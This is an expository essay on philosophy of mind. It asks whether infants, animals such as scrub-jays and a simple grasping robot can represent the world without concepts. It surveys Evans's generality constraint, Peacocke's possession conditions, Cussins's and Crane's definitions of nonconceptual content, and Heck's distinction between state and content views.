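# Nonconceptual Content: Whether a System Without Concepts Can Represent the World

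## Representing the world, with and without concepts

In the philosophy of mind, a state has intentional content when it presents the world as being some way. The belief that a mug is full has content, and on most views so does the experience of seeing the mug. Nonconceptual content is content that a state can have even if its subject lacks the concepts needed to describe that content correctly. The Oxford philosopher Gareth Evans introduced the notion into analytic philosophy in 1982. Philosophers have disagreed ever since about whether any states have such content and, if so, which creatures or machines could be in them.

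Suppose an adult, an eight-month-old infant and a simple robot each reach for the same coffee mug. The adult sees it on the table, thinks it is full, and lifts it slowly to avoid spilling. The infant leans over and closes a hand on the rim. The robot has a camera, a gripper and a short program that steers the gripper toward any upright cylinder in the image, and it also grasps the mug. The adult almost certainly represents the mug as a mug with coffee in it. The infant doesn't know what coffee is or what mugs are for, but it would be strange to conclude that the mug doesn't look any way at all to the infant. One might wonder whether saying that the robot "represents" the mug is only a convenient way to talk about its wiring. The question is whether the infant and the robot also represent the mug and, if so, what they represent it as.

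### Content and error

The word "intentional" comes from a Latin phrase for aiming a bow and arrow at something, according to Cussins (1992) in *Content, Embodiment and Objectivity*, and here it has nothing special to do with intending. A state with content is directed at the world in that sense, and it can hit or miss. Crane (1992), in the chapter *The nonconceptual content of experience*, offers a minimal definition along these lines. To have content is to represent the world as being a certain way, and so to have a correctness condition, the condition under which the state represents the world correctly. The adult's belief is correct if the mug is full. A thought's correctness conditions are its truth conditions. "Accurate" is a more natural word than "true" for an experience, but the idea is the same.

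The adult may have taken a shadow inside the mug for coffee. Some errors of this kind persist even after the person discovers them. In the Müller-Lyer illusion, two equal lines, one with arrowheads at its ends and the other with reversed arrowheads, still look unequal to someone who has just measured them. Kelly, in *What Makes Perceptual Content Non-conceptual?*, uses the case to explain why Evans thought perceptual states are independent of beliefs. The experience is wrong while the belief is right, so the two must have separate correctness conditions.

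The possibility of error is also a rough test of how seriously to take talk of content. One of Crane's examples is a tree whose 70 rings carry the information that it is 70 years old. If one hard year had left no ring, the tree would have only 69 rings at age 70. A forester who counted them would get its age wrong, but it is hard to find any mistake in the tree. Crane uses the tree only as an illustration, and he notes that some philosophers, including Cussins, deny that such information is content. The robot is a harder case. If its gripper closes on a poster of a mug, it is somewhat tempting to say that the robot took the poster for a mug, since its builders made it to pick up mugs and this time it failed. A theory of content should settle whether the failure is one of representation or just of machinery.

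### Two ways of thinking of one thing

Two thoughts can be correct in exactly the same circumstances and still differ for the person who has them, as the German logician Gottlob Frege pointed out in 1892. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Nonconceptual Mental Content* (2003) gives the example of Oedipus, who marries Jocasta without knowing that she is his mother. The thought that Jocasta is beautiful and the thought that Oedipus' mother is beautiful ascribe the same property to the same woman, yet Oedipus could accept the first and reject the second without making a logical error. As Peacocke (2001) words Frege's test in *Does Perception have a Nonconceptual Content?*, contents p and q differ if and only if someone for whom the question arises could rationally judge that p without judging that q. By that test Oedipus has two thoughts, which refer to the same woman but differ in sense,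 the way each presents her to him.

Oedipus is willing to marry the woman when he thinks of her in one way and horrified when he thinks of her in the other. The two ways of thinking differ in what philosophers call cognitive significance, the difference a content makes to what its subject perceives, judges and does. Cussins's own theory starts from the distinction between cognitive significance and correctness. The mug and the liquid in it determine whether the adult's thought is true, but they don't by themselves determine how the adult thinks of the mug.

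In this debate, a concept is a constituent of a thought. A thinker can master it and use it again in other thoughts. An adult who can think that the mug is full can also use the concept "full" to think that a bathtub is full. Evans made such reuse a strict requirement on thought, which he called the generality constraint. Concepts in this sense are abstract, like the thoughts they belong to, but mastering one is a psychological achievement that an infant may not have managed yet.

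### The conceptual constraint

Much of the debate concerns the conceptual constraint. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy formulates it, a theorist specifying what someone thinks or says must use only concepts that person has. This constraint follows from two premises. The first is that a specification should be as faithful as possible to how the subject takes the world to be. If someone believes that their car is parked in the driveway, a description of the same state of affairs in terms of particle physics would state the facts correctly but misdescribe the belief. The second is that how a subject takes the world to be depends on the concepts the subject has.

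The constraint is hard to deny for beliefs. Extending it to perception is more contentious, though an attractive argument supports doing so. Peacocke argued in 1983, in a passage that Crane quotes, that an experience can hardly present the world as being a certain way if its subject cannot appreciate what that way is. By this argument, the infant cannot see the mug as a mug.

Crane accepts something close to that last step but still thinks the argument proves too much. He imagines a scientist and a child looking at a cathode ray tube from the same position and in the same light. The child has no concept of such a tube, yet the two experiences seem to present the world in much the same way, and the likeness seems to involve more than bare sensation. When the child later learns what a cathode ray tube is, there must be some continuity in how it looks before and after, or it becomes mysterious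 how the child could come to recognise it. A defender of the second premise can answer that both viewers have the concepts grey, shiny and tubular, and that these capture what their experiences share. That answer is fair for a schoolchild but much less plausible for the infant at the table, who would need to have mastered the concepts shiny and tubular before anything could look shiny or tubular.

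Defenders of nonconceptual content keep the first premise and reject the second. They care no less than their opponents about the subject's own point of view, but they claim that describing it faithfully sometimes requires the theorist to use concepts the subject lacks. Peacocke, who came round to this position, gives an example from Ernst Mach. A square standing on one corner can look like a tilted square or like an upright diamond, although its shape stays the same. On Peacocke's account, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy summarises, a viewer who sees a tilted square perceives a symmetry about the bisectors of the sides, while a viewer who sees a diamond perceives a symmetry about the bisectors of the angles. The theorist has to mention bisectors to say how the figure looks, but the viewer can see it either way without ever having heard of them.

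Another way to escape the constraint is to give up the first premise. Robert Stalnaker identifies the content of any state with the set of possible worlds in which the state is correct. Few believers know any possible-worlds semantics, so all content, including that of beliefs, comes out as nonconceptual. Followers of Bertrand Russell build contents out of the objects and properties that a state concerns, with a similar result. On their view, Oedipus's two thoughts have the same content. These theories have their uses, but they leave no difference in kind between what the adult believes about the mug and what the adult sees.

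### Evans and his successors

Evans died of cancer in 1980, at 34, and left his book *The Varieties of Reference* unfinished. John McDowell completed it from Evans's notes, according to a review in the London Review of Books, and later became the best-known opponent of its idea of nonconceptual content. The phrase "non-conceptual information" first appears in a footnote, where Evans contrasts what people learn through their senses with what they learn from the testimony of others. He adds that this is one of many places where his position depends on further work.

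*Introduction*, Grush's 1998 overview of Evans's philosophy, explains why Evans needed the idea. The adult looking at the mug thinks "that mug is full". Evans agreed with Frege that the adult must be thinking of the mug in some particular way, but he held that no description could supply it. The adult might understand the phrase "the mug that my sister bought in Lisbon" and fail to realise that this is the mug. The same can happen with any other description, so by Frege's test the thought about *that mug* differs from every descriptive thought. There must then be ways of thinking of a thing that do not consist in applying descriptive concepts to it. Evans explained them partly by the live perceptual link between thinker and object, and partly by the thinker's practical grasp of where the object is. For example, to hear a sound as coming from the left is, at least partly, to be ready to turn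 left.

An example from the same book helps to separate the concepts that a theorist needs from those that the owner of a state needs. Evans describes a photograph of a red ball on a yellow square, and Grush (2018), in *Understanding Evans*, quotes his formula for its content:

Red(x) & Ball(x) & Yellow(y) & Square(y) & On Top Of(x, y)

Whoever writes the formula down must have the concepts red and ball, but the photograph has no concepts. Evans also thought that a conceptual description of a photograph always loses something. The formula also leaves out which ball it was, since it fits any red ball on any yellow square. But to judge whether the camera worked properly, one has to compare the picture with the ball that was in front of the lens. Grush is right to insist on the difference between the accuracy of a content and the accuracy of the mechanism that produces it, because critics of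 Evans have confused the two. The same distinction applies to the robot, whose camera may be in perfect condition whether or not the robot represents anything.

Peacocke and Cussins developed the idea differently. Peacocke proposed to specify the content of an experience by all the ways of filling the space around the perceiver that would make the experience correct, down to the hue and orientation of the surface at each point. For Cussins, the theorist captures the significance of seeing the mug by referring to the perceiver's abilities to grasp it, follow it as it moves and respond when it changes. His proposal bears more directly on the infant and the robot, since both have some abilities of this sort.

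### Whole subjects and their parts

Evans was not always clear about whose states he had in mind. He held that perceptual information is unconscious until it reaches a system that thinks and reasons, whereas most later writers have been concerned with conscious experience. In 1969, Daniel Dennett had distinguished states of a person from subpersonal states, which belong to parts of the person's cognitive machinery. People ascribe a state to the person when they say that the adult recognises the mug, while a vision scientist ascribes a subpersonal state when saying that the early visual system judges depth from the slight disparity between the two retinal images.

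Early vision is the standard example of subpersonal content. David Marr's theory of it, from around 1980, includes states that register zero-crossings, which are roughly the places where brightness changes most sharply and an object's edge is therefore likely to be. Hardly anyone who sees has the concept of a zero-crossing. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy sets out an argument that these states don't require the concept, because they are cut off from the rest of what the person believes. The person's beliefs do not alter them, and the person cannot draw inferences from them. This is a better argument than pointing out that people are unaware of the states, since even an unconscious belief that the earth goes round the sun requires the concept of the sun. Noë and Thompson (2002), in *Vision and Mind*, describe this separation from belief as part of the orthodox picture of vision, which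 they go on to question.

McDowell does not accept that subpersonal states literally have content. They have only "as if" content: scientists may describe the visual system as though it represented edges, but it is the person who sees. At the end of a 1994 paper that Noë and Thompson reprint, he accepts that there is an interface between the nervous system and its surroundings, but denies that there is one between the mind and the world, where the mind would receive nonconceptual items and put them into conceptual form. Dennett, quoted in the Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science, answers critics of subpersonal talk that parts of the brain turn out to do things strikingly like guessing and deciding, and that the likeness justifies extending the ordinary words to them. Others reply that McDowell's view conflicts with the practice of cognitive science.

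These replies show that talk of subpersonal content is useful, which McDowell can accept. A stronger reply would show that early vision can itself be in error. There is at least a case for that, since a state whose function is to register edges may occur where there is only a shadow. But even if subpersonal content is real, it would tell us little about the adult's experience of the mug. The controversy is over how the mug looks to the adult at the personal level, and everyone already agrees that the adult lacks subpersonal concepts such as that of a zero-crossing.

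The robot's image-processing program is in much the same position as early vision. It is less clear whether the robot as a whole also has a state that presents the mug. Some philosophers reserve the personal level for rational agents who can answer for their actions, which excludes infants and animals as well as machines. According to the Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science, most cognitive scientists use "person" to mean only an individual cognitive system. They tend to count a capacity as the individual's own when it is well enough integrated into the individual's behaviour. How much integration is enough remains open, but a program whose only effect is to close one gripper seems to have little.

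### Two questions

Two questions are easy to confuse here. The first is whether a state's content can go beyond its owner's concepts, for example whether the adult, who has plenty of concepts, can see the mug in a way that none of them captures. The second is whether a system with no concepts can have states with content at all.

One can consistently hold that perceptual experience has nonconceptual content and that a creature without concepts could not have such content. Peacocke held both views in 1992. He argued that perceptual experience is finer in grain than the perceiver's concepts, and in the same book he argued against what is now called the autonomy thesis, the view that a creature could have nonconceptual content without having any concepts. He later changed his mind about the autonomy thesis.

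The inference in the other direction is also weaker than it looks. If the infant represents the mug and has no concepts, then at least one creature has states that represent things it has no concepts for. Evans went further. He argued that humans share perception and memory with animals, and that animals have no beliefs in the demanding sense that involves judging for reasons, so perceptual information must be more primitive than belief. Kelly replies that this is an intuition and will not persuade anyone who starts from the opposite one. Someone convinced that human perception is inseparable from reasons can grant that animals perceive nonconceptually and conclude that their perception differs in kind from ours. Peacocke finds it more plausible that humans and animals share some perceptual content. The continuity of human development and evolution supports this view but does not prove it.

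The answer to either question may also depend on how much it takes to have a concept. If it takes only the ability to tell mugs from other things and to act on them suitably, the infant may already have the concept of a mug, and a somewhat better robot might too. Any evidence that they represent the mug would then equally be evidence that they represent it conceptually.

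## What a system must be able to do to possess a concept

Philosophers disagree widely about what a creature must be able to do to have a concept. The weakest standard requires only that it can tell mugs, say, from other things. Stricter standards require it to use its representation of mugs when no mug is in view, to combine that representation freely with others, to appreciate what counts as a reason for judging that something is a mug, or to state such reasons in words. Under a stricter standard, fewer creatures have concepts, but any evidence that the rest represent the world is unaffected, so more representation counts as nonconceptual.

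A standard for possessing a concept deserves acceptance only if there is some independent reason to think that the creatures that meet it differ in an interesting way from those that don't. Otherwise, people can choose the standard that gives the answer they want. For example, someone who wants infants to have nonconceptual content can say that having a concept requires speech, and someone who wants to avoid that conclusion can say it requires only the ability to sort things.

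### Telling things apart

The simple robot arguably meets the weakest standard, since its program makes it steer toward upright cylinders and ignore everything else. But it would also steer toward vases and pictures of mugs, so its sorting doesn't show whether it has the concept of a mug, of a cylinder or of a certain pattern in a camera image.

Sorting can also occur without a concept, at least if a concept is something a person can think with. The Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science gives the example of English speakers, who hear a sharp difference between /r/ and /l/, though hearing an /r/ doesn't require a representation of that sound that they could use in deliberate thought. People can also have a concept but sort badly. A person who thinks that arthritis can occur in muscles will apply the concept to the wrong ailments. On externalist theories, which hold that what a concept refers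 to depends partly on facts outside the thinker, that person's concept still refers to arthritis.

The weak standard would also change the debate about adults. Anyone who can tell two very similar reds apart would have a concept of each, so the well-known argument that people see more shades than they have concepts for would fail at its first step.

Researchers who study animals often use "concept" in roughly this weak sense. They may mean only that an animal's responses generalise to a whole category, or that it has learned an abstract distinction such as same versus different. A philosopher who denies that the animal has concepts can accept all their results.

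### Thinking about absent things

In most experiments on concepts, people respond to something in front of them. Shea (2022), in *Concepts as plug play devices*, points out that people also use concepts to work out what is true or what to do when no stimulus prompts them. In *Concepts at the Interface*, Shea (2024) builds a theory around this offline use. He asks readers to imagine a skiing crab in a graduation gown. Nobody has seen one, but most people can picture it and have some idea of what the crab does with its claws.

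On Shea's account, the concepts of a crab and of skiing can combine into a new thought, much as words combine into a sentence. Each concept also gives access to information stored elsewhere in the mind, including facts, images, motor routines and feelings. Concepts are therefore an interface between general-purpose reasoning and special-purpose systems, such as those that plan movements or routes. Shea uses the word "concept" only for the element that combines, not for the information it gives access to. The infant may share some of the adult's information about mugs, such as how to grip the rim, but it has the concept only if it also has an element that can combine with others to form thoughts about mugs.

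Shea takes concepts to be mental representations, a view the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy calls the default position in cognitive science. Philosophers who follow Frege take concepts to be abstract parts of what a person thinks. On either view, one can ask what a thinker must be able to do to have a concept.

Requiring offline use excludes the robot, which has no input to act on once someone switches off the light. Many animals meet the requirement. Western scrub-jays, which Nicola Clayton and her colleagues have studied, can remember where they stored food some time ago. The philosopher Elisabeth Camp, whose work Martínez-Manrique discusses at length in *Systematicity and Conceptual Pluralism*, points to animals that reach a goal in stages. Such an animal has to represent a state of affairs that is not yet present in its surroundings.

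However, the standard is a little too easy to meet on its own. The robot would meet it if its builders let it store the cylinder's last position for ten seconds, but this probably would not give it a concept. Quilty-Dunn has the opposite worry. He thinks it is unclear what counts as dependence on a stimulus, and he argues that concepts are representations of a certain sort, which a mind can have without any particular abilities. He cites empirical evidence that perceiving objects involves conceptual representations with the structure of propositions before a creature can use them in inference. If he is right, the infant could have concepts that it cannot yet do much with, and every standard based on an ability would be mistaken.

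### The generality constraint

By Evans's own standard, for example, someone who can think that John is happy and that Harry is friendly must also be able to think that John is friendly and that Harry is happy. His reason is that thinking that an object has some property takes two separable abilities. Thinking that John is happy takes an ability to think of John and a conception of being happy, and thinking that Harry is friendly takes an ability to think of Harry and a conception of being friendly. Someone with these four abilities has everything the two new thoughts require.

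Someone who can think of m individuals and n properties can combine them into m × n thoughts. With 20 acquaintances and 30 character traits, 50 abilities are enough for 600 thoughts, and meeting one more person immediately makes another 30 available. A creature might instead acquire each of its states separately, so that the state we describe as "John is happy" has nothing in common with the state we describe as "John is friendly". Both descriptions contain the name "John", but it would be hard to find anything in the creature that corresponds to that name.

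The philosophers Jerry Fodor and Zenon Pylyshyn similarly observed in 1988 that we do not find people who can think that John loves Mary but cannot think that Mary loves John. They offered this as an empirical generalisation about minds, which a theory of mental architecture should explain. A creature with only isolated thoughts would be a counterexample to it. Evans's constraint is instead a condition on thinking, so it implies that such a creature's states would not be thoughts at all.

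A creature fails the constraint if it has the abilities that seem to make up a thought but could not put them together under any circumstances. The constraint concerns what a thinker can entertain, so a person who is certain that Harry is miserable still passes, since denying that Harry is happy requires understanding that thought. A thinker doesn't fail merely because it has never had a thought or is too tired or bored to have it. Evans also allowed an exception for predicates that don't suit their subject, as in "the number seven is happy".

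Infants may fail in this way. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes the view that they track objects with a specialised system whose resources are not available for thinking about anything else. An infant might then expect a mug to go on existing behind a box but be unable to use that representation in any other thought. Beck makes a related argument about animals' sense of quantity, and one could ask whether language models are limited in the same way.

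### Partial recombination

Many creatures recombine some of their representations but not all. A honeybee that can represent nectar as 200 metres north of the hive and water as 300 metres south can presumably also represent nectar as 300 metres south. It is much less clear that the bee can combine its representation of nectar with representations of anything other than places.

Carruthers (2012), in *Invertebrate concepts confront the generality constraint (and win)*, distinguishes several versions of the generality constraint. He rejects some as ill-motivated and argues that the others support the claim that invertebrates have concepts. Aguilera Dreyse (2011), in *Do honeybees have concepts?*, argues, in reply to Carruthers's earlier work, that bees do not satisfy the constraint. *Varieties of the generality constraint* warns against invoking it without specifying an interpretation. For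 example, a bee's representation of nectar probably satisfies the constraint if a concept only has to combine with some other concepts, but probably doesn't if a concept has to combine with all of them.

Camp also thinks this is a matter of degree, and she distinguishes three notions of a concept. The least demanding covers any representational abilities that recombine, even if stimuli trigger them. The moderate notion also requires that the creature can use them on its own initiative, independently of present stimuli. The most demanding adds that the thinker can reflect on how well supported its thoughts are, which Camp assumes requires language. She argues that a chimpanzee would never have many of the thoughts that Evans's constraint covers, because they are useless for any problem it faces. Camp treats full generality as an ideal that even humans don't quite reach, since some combinations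 are so absurd that nobody would ever think them.

Martínez-Manrique replies that this confuses what thinkers do with what they are able to do. I think he is right about humans, because readers can imagine Shea's absurd skiing crab as soon as he suggests it. The chimpanzee is a harder case, because an animal that has no use for a combination will usually behave like one that cannot form it. Training can help tell them apart, since a reward gives the animal a use for the combination. A 2008 review by Derek Penn and colleagues, on which Martínez-Manrique relies, found that animals perform poorly on many tasks involving abstract relations even after special training. They do recombine representations, but the observable features of things limit how they do so. This suggests that the limit is at least partly one of ability.

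Martínez-Manrique nevertheless thinks that such animals have concepts, and he reads Evans's constraint in a way that allows this. Evans wrote of the thoughts we can credit a subject with, and Martínez-Manrique takes the constraint to be a rule about ascribing beliefs. On this reading, anyone who credits a creature with the beliefs that a is F and that b is G must allow for crediting it with the beliefs that a is G and that b is F. The rule doesn't specify how the creature's mind is built. A scrub-jay could have real representations of food and of a location, and use both to find its store, without ever combining them into a structure that matches the sentence "there is food at that location". We could then be realists about the bird's concepts while treating talk of its beliefs mainly as a way to predict its behavior.

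This description of the jay is attractive, but it gives up much of what made the constraint plausible. Evans proposed the constraint because he held that a thinker exercises separable abilities of its own in having a thought. If the jay never joins the two representations, perhaps only the people describing it can form the four combinations.

I think partial recombination is good evidence that a state has separable parts. A bee that can represent either of two substances at either of two places doesn't need four unrelated states. Partial recombination is weaker evidence that the parts are concepts, since a part that can combine only with places is of little use for thinking. There may be no exact number of combinations that makes a representation a concept. Cussins explains generality as the product of two other factors.

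### Reasons, and words for them

A thinker could combine concepts freely and still not understand why one judgement is better supported than another. An adult who judges that a mug is full may notice that a lamp casts a shadow inside it, and take this as a reason to reconsider. A jay may also respond to evidence, abandoning a hiding place after finding it empty, but it need not take the empty hole as a reason for judging that the food has gone.

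McDowell connects having a concept with being able to justify judgements that use it. If justifying a judgement means articulating one's reasons for it, and only language users can do that, then only they have concepts. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives two replies. The first is that the thinker's judgements need only be justified, whether or not the thinker can show that they are. The second is that the thinker must identify the justification but can do so without communicating. Suppose a three-year-old bites a plastic strawberry, frowns and puts it back with the toys. The child seems to have taken its hardness as a reason to think it isn't food, but might struggle to say so.

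I find the second reply convincing. It would be strange to say that someone who loses speech in a stroke must also lose the concept of a mug. People also seem to have concepts they have no word for, as the Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science notes. Language could still matter by giving minds a general way to combine concepts. In *Symposium on Concepts at the Interface*, Shea calls this a key issue and points to experiments with geometrical figures and sound sequences as relevant evidence. But even if people need language to recombine their concepts freely, it doesn't follow that being able to talk is part of having a concept.

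### The jay and the five standards

The scrub-jay is a useful test case because it remembers its food stores. The table below covers the concept of food. The later verdicts in the table are provisional, because a lack of evidence that the bird can do something isn't proof that it can't.

| Standard | What the jay would have to do | Does it? | Has the concept? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Discrimination | Tell food from other things and treat it suitably | Yes | Yes |
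| Use apart from the stimulus | Be guided by a representation of food that is out of sight | Yes | Yes |
| Free recombination | Combine that representation with any other it has, useful or not | Probably not | Probably not |
| Appreciating grounds | Take something as a reason to judge that food is there | No good evidence | Probably not |
| Justification in words | State that reason | No | No |

The verdict on the bird changes at the row for free recombination, or one row later if partial recombination is enough. The bird and the evidence are the same in every row, but its memory of the food could have conceptual content under the first two rows, while under the last row any content it has must be nonconceptual.

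### Conditions for particular concepts

So far the standards have been the same for every concept. Peacocke asks what it takes to have one concept rather than another. In his 1992 book he identifies each concept by its possession condition, in the simplest cases with a statement of this form:

Concept F is the unique concept C to possess which a thinker must meet condition A(C).

Here C is a variable, and A(C) describes what the thinker must be prepared to do with the concept that replaces C. The condition must not presuppose that the thinker has mastered F, or the account will be circular.

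The concept "and" is the simplest example. To possess it, a thinker must find three kinds of step compelling, and must do so because of their form:

- from the two premises p and q, to p C q;
- from p C q, to p;
- from p C q, to q.

Peacocke calls an inference "primitively compelling" when the thinker finds it compelling without relying on a further argument. Suppose an adult believes that the mug is full and also believes that the coffee is hot. If she has the concept "and", she will find it compelling to combine these beliefs into one thought, and to infer either half from the combined thought. The concept "or" allows the first inference but not the second, since "the mug is full or the coffee is hot" doesn't imply that the mug is full. The theorist uses the word "and" to explain this condition for having the concept, but a thinker can meet the condition without understanding the explanation.

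Few concepts are this tidy. Most people who learn that something is a whale will infer that it is a mammal, but it is hard to say whether that inference is part of having the concept of a whale or just reflects something they have learned about whales. *Posséder un concept selon Peacocke* (2001) objects that Peacocke's theory depends on a dubious distinction of this kind, and also that it is circular. The psychological evidence is mixed. Some of it suggests that people draw on different information about the same category on different occasions, rather than on a single body of information. But children seem to acquire some groups of ideas together. According to the Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science, the key to grasping division is understanding that repeatedly dividing a quantity never reduces it to zero, which looks quite like a possession condition.

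*Thoughts Without Masters* (Greenberg 2000) questions a more basic assumption, which it calls the achievement view. Roughly, this is the view that a thinker can have a thought involving a concept only if they are disposed to satisfy some condition associated with that concept. The person who is wrong about arthritis is a problem for this view, because they appear to have thoughts about arthritis without having mastered the concept. Perhaps they can have these thoughts because they defer to doctors about what the word means. If so, the exception probably doesn't extend to infants or jays, which have nobody to defer to.

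Peacocke's condition for possessing an observational concept such as "square" (call it C) has to mention experience. In simplified form, when a thinker sees an object as square and takes the experience at face value, they must be willing to judge that the object is C. They must also be willing to judge that an object they aren't looking at is C when, and only when, they accept that it has the shape those experiences present. The experiences must present the shape in the right way, since one shape can look like a square or a diamond, as Mach's figure does. The conditions for "square" and "diamond" therefore mention different experiences, even though both concepts apply to the same shape.

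Here the theory of concepts depends on nonconceptual content. If seeing something as square already required the concept "square", a condition for possessing the concept that mentioned such experiences would presuppose the mastery it was supposed to explain. Peacocke avoids the circle by holding that the experience presents the shape nonconceptually. This argument doesn't rely on intuitions about infants or animals, but it will persuade only those who think a non-circular account of the concept must be possible. A conceptualist can deny this and say that children learn to see things as square and to think of them as square at the same time. The conceptualist then has to explain what children learn the concept from if they can't yet see anything as square.

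## Cussins's definition, and whether it sorts states or contents

Peacocke's condition for possessing the concept "square" relies on experiences that present a shape nonconceptually, so it needs a clear account of what makes a content nonconceptual. A theorist always has to use some concepts to say what a content is, so nonconceptual content can't be defined simply as content that involves no concepts. Cussins (1990), in *The connectionist construction of concepts*, gave a more careful definition while arguing against the way classical cognitive science models the mind. Several critics have since objected that definitions of this kind describe the subject who is in a state, not the state's content.

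### Properties first, then contents

Cussins defines two kinds of property and builds the two kinds of content out of them. In substance, the definition that Crane quotes is this:

- A property is conceptual if and only if a theory canonically characterises it only by means of concepts that an organism must have in order to have the property.
- A property is nonconceptual if and only if a theory canonically characterises it by means of concepts that an organism need not have in order to have the property.

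Conceptual content then consists of conceptual properties, and nonconceptual content of nonconceptual ones.

Under Cussins's definition, nearly all properties are nonconceptual. A man can be a bachelor without having the concept of a bachelor, and a stone can weigh 70 kilograms without having any concepts. Crane thinks this is the right result. The definition is interesting only for properties such as *believing* that someone is a bachelor, which consist at least partly in presenting the world in a certain way.

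Suppose Ana believes that her neighbour is a bachelor. To say what she believes, a theorist has to use the concept of a bachelor, and Ana must have that concept too. If she had no idea what marriage is, she might notice that he lives alone, but she couldn't believe that he is a bachelor. So the content of her belief is conceptual.

Suppose a motorcyclist enters a bend at 40 miles per hour. She grew up riding bikes without speedometers and never learned to measure speed in miles per hour, but she has a precise sense of how fast she is going, which guides when she brakes and how far she leans. That sense can be wrong, as when people who have just left a motorway feel that they are going more slowly than they are. She doesn't need the concept of miles per hour to feel her speed this way. The content is probably nonconceptual, but her not needing that concept isn't enough to show it, because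 "40 miles per hour" may not be the description that matters.

### Canonical, relative to a theory, and "need not"

Crane shows why the definition needs the word "canonically". Surely a person must have a concept of Vienna to think about it. But suppose that every mental property is identical with some brain property, and that thinking about Vienna is brain property B. A person can have B without having the concept of B; otherwise, only neuroscientists could think about Vienna. So if any true characterisation of a property would do, thinking about Vienna would be nonconceptual.

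A canonical characterisation describes a thing by the properties that a theory treats as essential to it. Cussins gives the example of gold, which physical theory canonically specifies as the substance with atomic number 79. The description "the yellow, shiny substance in the river-bed" picks out the same stuff without revealing its nature. The way a content presents the world is essential to it, so its canonical specification has to reveal how it does so. To someone thinking about Vienna, the world doesn't appear to contain instances of B.

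"40 miles per hour" has a similar defect as a description of the rider's sense of speed. It gives the right speed but leaves out how the speed strikes her, so her lack of that concept doesn't yet show that the content is nonconceptual. A canonical specification would presumably have to mention how soon she must brake to get round the bend and how far she can safely lean. Cussins would specify the content by referring to these abilities. The theorist needs concepts such as braking distance and angle of lean to do this, but the content is nonconceptual because the rider doesn't need them to feel her speed.

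The definition includes the phrase "relative to a theory" because B is a canonical characterisation for neuroscience. The same property can be conceptual relative to a theory of content and nonconceptual relative to a theory of the brain. Ana needs the concept of a bachelor whichever theory one holds; the theory only determines which description of her belief to test. Still, whether a property counts as conceptual depends heavily on the theory of content, since two such theories may disagree about what is essential.

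Lastly, the definition uses "need not have" rather than "does not have". Crane points out that someone who sees the sun shining may have the concepts of the sun and of shining, although seeing it doesn't require them. If the definition depended on which concepts people actually have, the rider's sense of speed would become a different kind of content once she learned to read a speedometer. The wording also affects what counts as evidence. Even if a thousand riders all have a concept, it may not be required, and one rider who lacks it is enough to show that it isn't.

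### Crane's version

Crane leaves properties out of his definition. He says a state S has a nonconceptual content P if and only if being in S does not entail possessing the concepts that canonically characterise P.

He also considers a simpler definition, that nonconceptual content is content without concepts as parts, but rejects it for two reasons. First, a person who sees that the sun is shining, and believes it for that reason, seems to believe what they see, so it would be odd if only the belief's content had parts. Second, the contents of early vision seem to have parts, such as those that represent zero-crossings, even though nobody needs the concept of a zero-crossing to see. If every part of a content were a concept, early vision would have conceptual content.

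Crane takes concepts to be the parts of a belief's content that explain inferences. Suppose Ana believes that her neighbour is a bachelor and that her dentist is one too, and knows that they are different people. She will tend to conclude that there are at least two bachelors. To explain why this inference is valid, we have to suppose that the same element, the concept of a bachelor, occurs in both her belief about the neighbour and her belief about the dentist. Crane makes no claim about the mechanism that produces such inferences, which could even be a giant table that lists a conclusion for every set of premises. Perceptions don't have to stand in these inferential relations to one another, so on his view their contents contain no concepts, though they may have some other kind of structure.

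However, Crane also holds that when someone believes what they see, the perception and the belief have the same whole content, p. Awkwardly, this makes p nonconceptual when a perception has it and conceptual when a belief has it. If the same content can be both, the two words seem to mark a difference between the states.

### The objection

In 2000 the philosopher Richard Heck separated two claims that earlier writers had treated as one. On the state view, a subject can be in a perceptual state without having the concepts needed to specify that state's content. On the content view, perceptions and beliefs have different kinds of content. Because the state view is about what a subject needs in order to be in a state, it is compatible with perceptions and beliefs having exactly the same content.

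The Brains Blog's *Concept Possession Isn't Good Enough* illustrates the gap with an analogy. A person must have an address to have a German bank account, but we can't learn from this what kind of thing a bank account is or what is in it. Likewise, even if someone needs certain concepts to have a belief but not to have an experience, we can't learn from this what the content of either is like.

The objection threatens many familiar arguments. Heck, in *Are There Different Kinds of Content?*, points out that people can see more shades of colour than they have concepts for, and that this supports only the state view. Speaks (2009), in *Nonconceptual content*, separates "absolutely" from "relatively" nonconceptual content and discusses the argument from fineness of grain under the relative kind. Byrne (2005), in *Perception and conceptual content*, finds it hard even to understand what the two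 sides disagree about. Philosophers still infer a special kind of content from a lack of concepts. Kaufmann (2026), in *Evolutionarily primitive social entities*, argues that conceptual thought and language depend on each other, that chimpanzees think without language, and that the plans behind their group hunts can therefore have nonconceptual content. A defender of the state view could accept all of this about the chimpanzees and still ask why their plans must have a different kind of content from a human hunter's.

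Thomas Crowther argued that each view can be combined with the denial of the other, according to Sanhueza Rodríguez (2021), in *Nonconceptualism and content independence*. If so, there are four positions:

| | Content composed of concepts | Content of some other kind |
|---|---|---|
| The state requires the concepts | Ana's belief, as followers of Frege understand it | Ana's belief, if its content is a set of possible worlds |
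| The state does not require the concepts | An infant's experience, if it has the same content as an adult's belief | An infant's experience, if its content is one of Peacocke's ways of filling the space around the perceiver |

Crane's definition of nonconceptual *content* may describe nonconceptual states instead. Josefa Toribio, whose formulations Sanhueza Rodríguez borrows, defines the state view as the claim that an experience is nonconceptual if its subject need not have, at the time, the concepts that a correct characterisation of its content would involve. Crane defines nonconceptual content in almost the same way, except that he has "canonical" where Toribio has "correct". Cussins's definition is open to the same objection unless the word "canonically" makes a real difference.

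### Cheap nonconceptual content

The upper right-hand cell of the table may look strange, since it contains a belief with nonconceptual content. Stalnaker's sets of possible worlds put every belief there. Ana must have the concept of a bachelor, but it isn't a part of the set of worlds in which her neighbour is one, since that set has only worlds as members. Russell's followers might instead give the content as an ordered pair:

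⟨the neighbour, the property of being a bachelor⟩

This pair has parts, but they are a man and a property, and neither is a concept.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes Stalnaker's approach as lifting the conceptual constraint for all states at once, whereas most defenders of nonconceptual content want to lift it only for some. One can reach Stalnaker's result without studying a single infant, animal or perceptual experience. For anyone who likes his theory, the state view has the advantage that it can still separate the rider's sense of speed from Ana's belief. Even if all contents were sets of worlds, beliefs might require concepts and experiences might not.

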